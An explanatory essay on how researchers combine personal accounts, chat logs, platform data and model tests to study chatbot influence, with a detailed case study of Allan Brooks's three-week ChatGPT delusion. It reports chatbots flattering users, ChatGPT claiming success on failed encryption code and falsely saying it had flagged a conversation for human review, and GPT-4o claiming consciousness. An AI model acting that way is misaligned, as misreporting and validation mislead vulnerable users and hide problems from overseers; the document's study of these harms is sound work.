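# Combining user testimony with behavioural data to study how AI influences people

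## What personal accounts and behavioural data can each show

People who use AI chatbots sometimes say that a chatbot led them to a belief, swayed a decision, or gave them a wrong idea of what information was available. Researchers, courts and regulators then want to know whether the system does this to people in general. One user's account cannot settle that, because the user has seen only their own conversations and does not know what they would have thought without them. Usage statistics are not enough either. For example, a finding that chatbots agree with most users who talk about quitting their jobs would not show whether anyone quit because of it. Some researchers therefore check what a person reports against records of what the person and the system did.

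Three invented cases illustrate the problem. A retired surveyor says a chatbot convinced him that the delivery vans in his street are watching him. A nurse says a chatbot talked her into resigning. A tenant asks a chatbot how to contest an eviction notice. The answer doesn't mention the free appeal his city offers, and he misses the deadline.

### Chatbots, context and sycophancy

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by making such predictions piece by piece. A chatbot is a product that a company builds around such a model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The model's context is the text it processes before replying: the newest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company that the user does not see, and in some products notes from earlier chats. Two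 people can therefore type the same question and get different answers. The nurse may also get a different answer if she asks "Should I resign?" in a new chat rather than after forty messages of complaint about her ward. Even repeating a question can produce a different answer, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure it in several ways, depending on the kind of influence at issue. A popular research definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes as one of its starting points, is that the model aligns its responses with the user's beliefs over the truth. This works for a factual belief, such as a surveyor's belief that vans are watching him, but works poorly for a decision, such as whether a nurse should resign, because nobody can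 look up the right answer. For decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead measures whether the chatbot gives a greater share of considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. The study also had a language model rate the chatbots' flattery from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), with 5 as neutral. Across 30 tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, the average rating was on the flattering side.

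Agreement alone is not a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) handles this by labelling each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that should have been corrected. It also reviews research on interpersonal advice in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. Such findings make the nurse's story more plausible, but they concern chatbots in general and don't show what happened in her conversation.

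### Testimony and anecdote

Testimony is a person's own account of what an AI system did and how it affected them. An anecdote is an account that someone offers as evidence with no record, comparison or count attached. If the nurse hands over the conversation, her story is no longer an anecdote, even if she tells it in the same words, because it now has a record attached.

Doctors have long argued about how much anecdotes can show. *Anecdotal Evidence* lists the usual reasons for distrust (faulty memory, foolish optimism and chance) but still calls the anecdote "an important engine of novel ideas in medicine". Doctors also use a more disciplined form, the case report, which describes one patient's diagnosis, treatment and outcome at length. *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports* explains that the writer of a case report deliberately keeps details with no present use so that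 others can combine them with similar cases years later. An account of a chatbot conversation can serve the same purpose if it includes the date, the product and what the person did next.

Philosophers mostly accept that people learn from what others tell them, but they disagree about how and when this happens (Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an encyclopedia entry, sets out the two main positions on when a listener should believe unchecked testimony. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons, not themselves drawn from testimony, to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that the listener may believe the speaker unless something indicates that the statement is false. A conversation log is useful on either view because it can supply a reason to think the speaker reliable or an indication that the statement is false.

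One objection from that debate also applies here. Testimony is not a single category, because the same person can be very reliable on one topic and unreliable on another. The nurse is very reliable on whether she resigned and now regrets it. She is less reliable on the exact wording of a reply she read in March, and even less so on why the model produced it.

Users know best what an exchange meant to them and what followed away from the screen, and chat records mostly lack this information. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) mentions ruined relationships and careers among the consequences that researchers found, and little of this harm takes place inside a chat window. Drug-safety reviewers use patients' narratives in a similar way. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* says that these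 narratives provide information on medical history and the time course of a suspected reaction, and that patients' own reports give a better view of changes in their quality of life. Chat records are particularly likely to miss regret, because a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice has no special reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

### Three kinds of behavioural data

Behavioural data are records of what users and systems did. They come in three kinds, and each has its own blind spot.

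A conversation log is the stored text of the exchanges between one user and a chatbot. It preserves exact words and their order, which people remember poorly. If the surveyor's log is complete, a reader can find out whether he or the chatbot first brought up surveillance. The log doesn't record what he did after he stopped chatting, and it may also lack a good part of his chatbot use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of 19 users who reported harm, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) caution that logs often omit some of a user's history. A single log also contains no other users to compare him with.

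Platform-wide data cover many users at once, so they can show how often something happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million Claude conversations and could therefore give rates for different types. Such data contain little of what personal accounts cover best, and usually only the company holds them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses Clio, Anthropic's tool for sorting chats into clusters, and notes that a collection of all chats yields different insights from a collection of reports in which people pick out what they found problematic. Outsiders without usage data can sometimes learn about patterns of use from public posts. The same paper cites an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to grow substantially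 after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. It adds that posts alone cannot support stronger claims about cause or absolute prevalence.

The remaining kind of evidence is a test, in which researchers send chosen messages to the model and record the replies. Its strength is that others can repeat it by sending the same messages. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is an audit of this kind, in which graders read how OpenAI's models handled delusional conversations. One grader noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the simulated user to "stay with me", and another noted that GPT-5 de-escalated the more delusional impulses. Because no real user takes part, a test like this provides evidence only about the model's side of the conversation, not about effects on people such as a changed belief or a lost job.

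### Five claims between a case and a pattern

A systemic pattern is a behaviour that a system shows repeatedly across users or conversations, at a rate that researchers can estimate. Dai and colleagues observe that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem at the level of the system. Between the nurse's story and the statement that a chatbot talks people into resigning lie five separate claims:

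1. The exchange took place.
2. The system said what the user alleges.
3. The system does so again under like conditions.
4. It does so at a rate that researchers can estimate.
5. The exchange changed the person.

The strongest evidence that the exchange took place is a log, preferably one that the user exports from the platform or that matches the company's own records. Testimony is weaker evidence. Platform statistics and tests are almost no help, because a model may be capable of a reply that it never gave to this nurse.

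Even an authentic log may not support a user's allegation about what the system said. The nurse might remember the chatbot saying "you should resign" when the log shows a list of reasons for and against. Or the log might contain that sentence, but also show that ten messages earlier she had asked the chatbot to argue for resignation as an exercise. Readers also have to interpret what they find. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* first thought that GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion, but on rereading found that the reply was repeating the same content in elaborate language. Another found a single sentence that both redirected the user and fed the delusion. The tenant's complaint is harder still to check because it concerns an omission. His log can confirm that the chatbot never mentioned the appeal, but somebody has to check with the city that the appeal existed.

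Tests can show whether the system repeats the behaviour under like conditions, but those conditions are hard to match. They include the model version, the context and how the researcher reaches the model. A researcher may use the ordinary chat product or the application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model directly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two can behave differently. Replies also vary by chance. If a model gives the troubling reply one time in five, five attempts in a row will still miss it about a third of the time, so a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the nurse was mistaken.

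Similar accounts from many users are also evidence that a behaviour recurs, and occasionally they are enough to prompt action. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI rolled the update back about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that complaints about this fault could spread unusually easily because it seemed to affect all kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects a few tenants in one city is less likely to get such wide attention.

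Accumulated accounts also cannot establish prevalence, which is the share of a stated total of messages, conversations or users in which something occurs. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot use led people to high confidence in outlandish beliefs. Dividing 300 by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025 gives a nearly meaningless figure of about one in 2.7 million. Some cases may not involve ChatGPT, the two counts cover different periods, and nobody knows how many people had such an experience but never found the organisation. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* starts from the premise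 that any risk figure needs a model linking the reported events to all such events in the world.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what reports can support under stated assumptions. They define a report-to-incidence ratio, the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. Suppose a group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, and its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users. Its true rate of harm is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This comparison requires only the reports, the make-up of the user population and the assumed limit on the group's ratio. It doesn't establish the average rate of harm, which could be one in ten or one in ten million. Estimating that rate takes either platform-wide data or further assumptions about who reports.

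Even with perfect data, how common a behaviour appears depends on whether it is measured as a share of conversations or of users. For example, a behaviour might occur in one conversation in a thousand, with each user having 200 conversations a year. If the risk is the same and independent in every conversation, about 18% of users encounter the behaviour at least once in the year. If the same few people encounter it repeatedly, the share of users is far smaller, even though the rate per conversation is the same.

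The remaining claim, that the exchange changed the person, is usually the one the user cares about. Assessing it requires comparing what happened with how the nurse's year would have gone without the chatbot. Her testimony is relevant, as is the log, which may show that she had drafted her resignation letter before she first asked. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or to none provide stronger evidence, but they give an average effect across participants and cannot establish what happened to her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a formal model in which even a reasoner who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires can spiral into a false belief when the chatbot is sycophantic. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the surveyor's case.

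Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others. A chatbot could urge users to resign in a tenth of all career conversations without influencing anyone. It could also have changed the nurse's life with a one-off reply that no test will ever reproduce, in which case her testimony would be true but there would be no pattern. Which missing evidence matters depends on who is asking. A court hearing her claim for damages may need little evidence about prevalence but a great deal about what the chatbot wrote and whether it influenced her. A regulator deciding whether the product must change will want to know how often this happens to other users.

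## One case from account to test: Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He thought it could break the encryption that protects the internet and power inventions such as a force-field vest. Unusually, Brooks could back up his story with his whole chat history, which he gave to The New York Times. Its reporters analysed the chats, showed parts of them to experts and tried excerpts on two other chatbots. The newspaper published its article that August, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* is a licensed reprint. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then studied the chats himself.

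### The account and the transcript

Brooks had no history of mental illness. He told the reporters that he had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. One afternoon his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved to physics and then to his own ideas, which ChatGPT praised as revolutionary. He began skipping meals and staying up late. He sent warnings about encryption to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and almost nobody answered. At the end of May he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used at work. Gemini said the chance that it was true was close to zero, and he stopped believing in it. Brooks wrote about the experience on Reddit, which is how the reporters found him.

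Brooks handed over a full export of his ChatGPT conversations. The reporters analysed the part that began on May 6, the day of the question about pi. It ran to more than 3,000 pages and 5,000 exchanges over 21 days. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, at least 11 for each of his.

The newspaper also reported that the conversation lasted 300 hours, or over 14 hours a day. It is unclear how the reporters counted, but the total probably includes long pauses, since reading a million words at 250 a minute takes about 67 hours and typing 90,000 words at 30 a minute takes 50.

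### What readers found in it

The reporters read hundreds of pages. For the rest, they used AI systems to search excerpts by theme and condense the logs into daily summaries, and they wrote code to check statistics about the conversation. They also selected the sections that the outside experts received. This matters mainly for claims about what the transcript lacks, since anyone with the transcript can look up a quoted sentence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company tries to cut off conversations of this sort or nudge the user to think differently. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, saw no sign of that in the hundreds of pages she read, out of 3,000 in total.

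Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now works at a Georgetown University research centre, identified an early turning point. Brooks had remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", and its tone shifted from fairly accurate to flattering. Eight hours after the first question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he did not, and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Toner thinks a chatbot continues whatever story the conversation has built up, and advice to get some sleep would have fitted badly into a story about a historic discovery.

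None of this would count as sycophancy if the mathematics had been good, so the reporters asked Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA. He was not persuaded by the formulas, which mixed the technical and everyday meanings of terms, or by the programs ChatGPT wrote to prove them. ChatGPT began by writing real code to attack encryption. When the code made little progress, ChatGPT reported success anyway, and Brooks didn't have the training to notice.

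Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist, was struck by how often ChatGPT wrote of threats and urged immediate action. He speculated that it had picked up the plots of thrillers in training, or that OpenAI had optimised it to keep people engaged. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, replied that the company wants users to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. The transcript can't show whether either of Moore's explanations is right, because it contains nothing about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

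The sharpest disagreement was about Brooks's mental state. Vasan saw what appeared to be signs of a manic episode with psychotic features in the chats. She also thought his cannabis use was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan was judging from what Brooks wrote during those weeks, whereas the therapist knew him in person but met him only after he had given up the belief.

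### Trying the conversation on Claude and Gemini

The reporters then ran a simple form of replay, in which a model receives the earlier part of a real conversation and writes the next answer. They sent excerpts, including ChatGPT's replies, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through the companies' APIs. Each excerpt ended with a message from Brooks, preceded by fewer than 20 messages of context.

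Claude and Gemini answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the reporters started. In one of the messages, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

This seems odd at first, because Gemini had brought Brooks back to reality. The reporters' explanation is that Gemini had received the whole story in his opening message, instead of piece by piece over many turns. That is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled. Brooks had asked Gemini to assess the story, whereas the reporters gave it excerpts from a conversation to continue, in which another chatbot had already endorsed everything. The version of Gemini he used at work may also have been different from the one the reporters tested.

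The test suggests that a model needs very little of the conversation to keep such a story going. Toner had said that chatbots are more likely to go wrong as a conversation gets longer. She also suspected that a ChatGPT feature that carries information over from earlier chats contributed. Claude and Gemini went along with the story without that feature and with only a small part of the 5,000 exchanges. The test doesn't show whether either would have started the story, since every excerpt already contained ChatGPT's praise. The article's note on methods also doesn't give the number of trials or a rule for deciding when two replies were similar.

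These results describe models from mid-2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* covers a later test by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down.

### Adler's classifiers

Adler used the transcript to test whether OpenAI could have detected the problem automatically. He ran a sample of the conversation through a set of classifiers, which are programs that decide whether a given label fits a message. OpenAI had developed them for research with MIT and made them open source. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness".

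Those percentages can't be called abnormal without a comparison. A chatbot that helps with recipes may also agree with the user most of the time, and appropriately so. Brooks's export included chats of that kind from before May 6, so running the same classifiers on them could provide a baseline for the same user and product. Classifiers also make mistakes, and a label such as "uniqueness" may fit almost any reply in a conversation about one person's discovery.

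Still, Adler's main point holds without a baseline. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog entry that also reprints parts of Adler's analysis, quotes a New York Times passage that supports him. According to the passage, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material early in 2025, but were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

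### The report that ChatGPT never sent

After the belief collapsed, Brooks wrote to ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this immediately. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks pressed it on whether this was true, it wrote that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was now marked for human review.

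ChatGPT could not do any of this. The transcript alone shows only that ChatGPT made the claim, and a reader needs to know how the product works to judge whether it was true. Even Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, began to wonder whether the company had added such a feature. He asked, and Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. According to the extracts in *Chatbot Psychosis*, one reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, he got a general message about chatbot errors and advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. The newspaper reports that he eventually received a reply that seemed to come from a person and acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

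OpenAI has not publicly contested the transcript and has pointed to improvements in ChatGPT. In August 2025, days before the article appeared, it announced better detection of distress and reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In October, a spokesperson told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT's responses to people in distress had since improved. The company gave a similar assurance in July 2026, when another user sued it over a manic episode, as reported in The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*.

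### What the transcript changed in Brooks's account

The newspaper did not report any contradictions between the transcript and what Brooks told its reporters. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he also had the transcript and could have used it to refresh his memory. A better test would have been to record his recollections before anyone looked at the transcript.

The transcript corrects something Brooks wrote at the time. In the message that the reporters replayed, he told ChatGPT that he had never doubted it. But he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times over the three weeks, starting on the first night, and each time it reassured him. His message alone suggests that he believed everything he read, while the transcript shows that he kept checking, but by asking ChatGPT itself, which could not give him an independent answer.

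When the illusion broke, Brooks wrote to ChatGPT that it had "literally convinced" him he was a genius, but the chats show more of a joint effort. The first vague ideas about mathematics and time were his. ChatGPT called them revolutionary, named the framework and proposed commercial uses. It also strengthened his worry that he had attracted unwelcome attention, telling him that surveillance by a security agency was now probable.

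### The five claims

The exchange almost certainly took place. The reporters had a full export of the chats and sent parts of it to OpenAI, which later treated the conversations as real in its statements. Adler studied the chats separately, which matters because The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as the article disclosed. The same evidence shows that ChatGPT wrote what Brooks alleges it wrote, often many times.

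The evidence that the system would do so again is indirect. The 50-odd reassurances came from one continuing conversation, so each may have made the next more likely. The newspaper's test covered Claude and Gemini, not ChatGPT. One part of the case recurs in Adler's description of another distressed user, who died in April 2025. That user believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

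OpenAI had already withdrawn its notoriously flattering April update when Brooks asked about pi, so that update alone can't explain what followed. The article does not name the model he used. If it was GPT-4o, outsiders can no longer rerun the conversation in the original product, because OpenAI retired that model in February 2026.

The case does not show how often ChatGPT users have experiences like Brooks's. The reporters chose him because his story was striking and well documented, and at the time ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Counting news reports would not help, since many describe the same man. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no new evidence. An article from Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07%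 of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, but the estimate does not separate those whom ChatGPT made worse from those who were already ill.

There is strong evidence that the conversation changed what Brooks did, but weaker evidence that it changed his mental state. He upgraded to a paid subscription, telephoned Canada's cyber security centre and sent out warnings that ChatGPT had drafted. It is hard to see how he would have sent those warnings if ChatGPT had not told him he had broken encryption. His friend Louis confirms much of the story. Louis was also drawn in by what Brooks passed on to him, which suggests that the material could persuade someone who was not up all night talking to ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether Brooks would have had some kind of crisis that spring anyway. Cannabis and lack of sleep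 may have contributed, though the conversation partly caused the lack of sleep.

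## How accounts are collected and who is missing

Reporters found Allan Brooks through Reddit. Other people complain to a government agency, join a support group, volunteer for a study or talk to an interviewer run by an AI company. These routes attract different people, and few produce accounts detailed enough for anyone to find the conversation they describe.

### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

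The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. It keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which helps investigators decide where to look. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers 93 complaints about ChatGPT from a single year. The subjects include subscriptions that were hard to cancel, a dog that fell ill after bad feeding advice, and delusions. Some people complained about cryptocurrency services they mistook for xAI.

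The complaints that Gizmodo printed give at most a state, a month and an age band, plus whatever the writer chose to include. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication, but she gave no dates and didn't quote the chatbot. A user in Washington State gave the date, model, session length (57 minutes) and number of exchanges (71). That complaint is nearly a usable record, but it ends with a description of itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it. If so, ChatGPT may have supplied the model name, which chatbots often get wrong, and part of the description of the harm.

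Even an unverified complaint can point to a behaviour worth testing. In April 2025, a user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to be contacting human support and later said it had contacted nobody. Brooks received much the same false assurance at the end of May, so his story can't have inspired the complaint.

Outsiders cannot easily follow up on these leads. Officials removed identifying details before releasing the complaints, and the FTC does not respond to each one, so often nobody asks the writer for the missing log. In some cases, the log no longer exists. One parent told the agency that ChatGPT had brought up a joke about assaulting a child during a conversation about the death of the parent's son. The parent kept screenshots but deleted every conversation.

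### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded the Human Line Project in 2025. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, he approached policymakers, lawyers and academics, concluded that they lacked research, and began collecting stories from Reddit. He also used an online form, which had received more than 50 submissions when Futurism covered the group. The project's support group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

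Some of those members are friends and relatives of users. They can report on a user who is unable or unwilling to give their own account, and may have noticed changes that the user missed, though they may never have seen the conversation.

The project also connects people with lawyers and mental health professionals (The National, *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis*, 2025). Brooks, a moderator, has sued OpenAI. None of this makes members' accounts false, but the accounts are not independent, because members read one another's stories and may adopt the same words for what happened. One member told The National that he sees others doing what he did six months earlier, and finds it scary how common it is. But people join the group because of such experiences, so what he sees there doesn't show how common they are elsewhere.

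The group also tries to change what happens to its members. In Futurism's *Reality Check*, moderators and members say that it has kept several users who were close to a breakdown from having one. A researcher who wants an account unaffected by the group should therefore record it before the person joins.

### SPIRALS and its nine interviews

Researchers at Stanford and three other universities collect accounts through the web page of a project called SPIRALS. Visitors who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot can describe it and, if they wish, add transcripts. Collecting both from the same person is the most direct way to pair an account with a log. Because the transcript is optional, the project can also include people who have deleted their chats or consider them too private to share.

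For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, members of the same network, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer worked from a list of topics but could follow up on whatever the person brought up. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. The chatbot validated them strongly, and some came to see it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was sentient or alive. Some publicised their work with it or pursued patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

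The interviews are good evidence of how these people understood what happened and in what order, but poor evidence of what sets off a spiral. For example, starting with practical tasks can't be a warning sign by itself, since plenty of people who never have a spiral start that way too. Nine interviews can also miss things. If one in five people with such experiences had stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice, there would be a 13% chance that none of nine randomly chosen people had done so.

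AI incident databases mostly collect published reports instead of asking people directly. The OECD entry on Brooks, for instance, summarises press coverage. Such entries help researchers find cases and trace the original articles, but they rarely include a log, and the databases leave out people whose stories no journalist covered.

### When the company asks its own users

Anthropic interviews people on a much larger scale, using an interviewer that runs on Claude. Anthropic (2025) first tried it on 1,250 professionals recruited through websites that offer small paid tasks. It then invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It asked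 only later how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

Of those interviewed, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. About 11% raised sycophancy as a concern, including an American who said that Claude had reinforced their inaccurate view of family problems. Around 5%, or roughly 4,000 people, described emotional dependence on AI that they had experienced or observed first-hand. By comparison, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many experiences never become complaints.

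Anthropic's later study, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), paired interviews with usage data and surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It found almost no relationship between how much people used Claude and their well-being, but people who felt in control of their use tended to report higher well-being. Participants' average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) adds that Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. The study can't establish whether AI affected anyone's well-being, because it only found correlations.

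The main limit of these studies is who was available to answer. *Before You Cite That Study* points out that Anthropic talked to Claude users because it had access to them, and recommends asking whether a sample's bias matters for the particular claim. The bias matters a great deal for the claim that AI has helped 81% of people, since those it disappointed may have stopped using it, but much less for the claim that some users become dependent. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, people in the well-being study who had cut down on Claude were more likely to skip the second survey, and some of them may have cut down because it was harming them.

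Respondents may also find it awkward to criticise Claude when Claude is the interviewer. One South Korean respondent, who had confided in Claude instead of a friend and then lost the friend, addressed the interviewer as "you". Others may find a machine easier to talk to than a person, so it isn't clear which way this skews the answers. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, although staff reviewed the quotations before publication. Anthropic chose the questions, and it acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. The same post presents results from a pilot earlier in 2026, in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

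Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to check its users' accounts against their logs, but its terms describe a more limited comparison. For interviews since late March 2026, it may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. These summaries might show that people who report dependence use Claude differently, but not whether Claude wrote a particular sentence. Anthropic explains that in the December 2025 interviews, the interviewer could draw on earlier conversations if the user had switched on Claude's memory. This could help people remember, but it makes their accounts less independent of the logs.

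### An intake record that can be linked to data

An account is much easier to check if whoever takes it down asks for certain details at the start:

- **Date.** When the exchange took place and when the person gave the account. A date could show, for instance, whether a user had the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.
- **Product and model version.** The app or website, the subscription plan and the model name. The record should say whether the name came from a menu or from the chatbot.
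- **Memory and custom settings.** Whether the chatbot could use earlier chats, and any standing instructions from the user. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT had brought up their name and school after they cleared its memory, so the user's belief about a setting and a screenshot of it belong in separate fields.
- **Exact words recalled.** What the user typed and what the chatbot answered, with remembered quotations kept apart from the general sense. The person should write this down before opening the log.
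- **What the person did next.** Actions with dates, and any evidence from outside the chat, such as the nurse's resignation letter.
- **Other events at the time.** Illness, medication, drug use, lost sleep, bereavement or trouble at work, and what the person already believed or planned.
- **Consent by purpose.** Separate permission to store the account, read the log, link it to company data, send its messages to a model again, quote from it and pass it to a court or regulator.

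Researchers should also record who is reporting and whether a chatbot helped write the account. They can use a random code to link the account to the log and store the person's name elsewhere.

The interviewer should begin with open questions, such as "What happened?" and "What did you do after that?" Starting with "Did the chatbot pressure you into resigning?" would give the nurse both a culprit and an explanation. She may repeat them in later answers, and may even come to remember pressure that she had not noticed at the time. Specific questions are still necessary because people leave things out, but they should come later, and the record should show which details came up only when the interviewer asked about them.

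SPIRALS opens by asking about harm, while Anthropic began by asking about people's hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that its order may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between hopes and fears. It argues that the order can't fully explain its results, since some hopes and fears went together far more often than others. That is a fair defence of its findings about those tensions, but it doesn't show how much the order raised the number of positive answers. Anthropic could have measured this by asking a random half of participants about their concerns first.

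### People who don't report

Some people cannot give an account. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), the FTC commissioner writes that 16-year-old Adam Raine left no note when he took his own life, but left long logs of his conversations with ChatGPT. Others can read those logs but can't ask him what the words meant to him.

People who still hold the belief have no reason to complain about it. During his three weeks, Brooks contacted government agencies to warn them about encryption, not to report ChatGPT. A developer in the Human Line network searched the web and found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos by people who appeared to be in similar crises. None of this would appear in a complaints register. The tenant whose chatbot left out the free appeal would also be missing, unless he later learned about the appeal.

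Other accounts are missing because people are ashamed of their AI use or keep it secret. In a survey by the research institute RAND of people aged 12 to 21, covered in Attack of the Fanboy's *A new study found 1 in 5 teenagers are turning to ChatGPT* and TRT Haber's *Araştırma*, about 63% of those who used chatbots for emotional support had told nobody. They may not all have been ashamed, but parents can't report conversations they don't know about. Adults hide their use too. In Anthropic's first study, 69% of the general sample mentioned a stigma around using AI at work.

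Most of the young people in the RAND survey found the advice helpful, but satisfied users seldom write to a regulator. When they do, it may be because they have lost the product. One person told the FTC that they had been improving with GPT-4o's help but became seriously unwell when OpenAI removed it.

Publicity increases reporting because people learn from news stories that their experience has a name and that somebody is collecting accounts of it. The Human Line Project's collection grew from about 50 submissions to almost 300 documented cases during a period of heavy press coverage. The growth could reflect more harm, more awareness or both.

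### How reporting rates can reverse a comparison

Differences in reporting matter most when someone uses complaints to compare products. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and 200 reports of harm, while chatbot B has 10 million users and 50 reports. B looks worse, with 5 reports per million users against 2 for A. But suppose also that only 5% of the people affected by A report it, compared with 25% for B, perhaps because B has been in the news. Dividing the reports by those percentages gives the number of people affected:

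| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Reports | 200 | 50 |
| Reports per million users | 2 | 5 |
| Share of affected people who report | 5% | 25% |
| People affected | 4,000 | 200 |
| People affected per million users | 40 | 20 |

In this example, B has 2.5 times as many reports per user as A, but people affected by B are five times as likely to report as people affected by A, so A is twice as harmful. A is the more harmful of the two whenever people affected by B are more than 2.5 times as likely to report. The calculation assumes that every report is accurate and concerns a different person, which would not be true of a real register.

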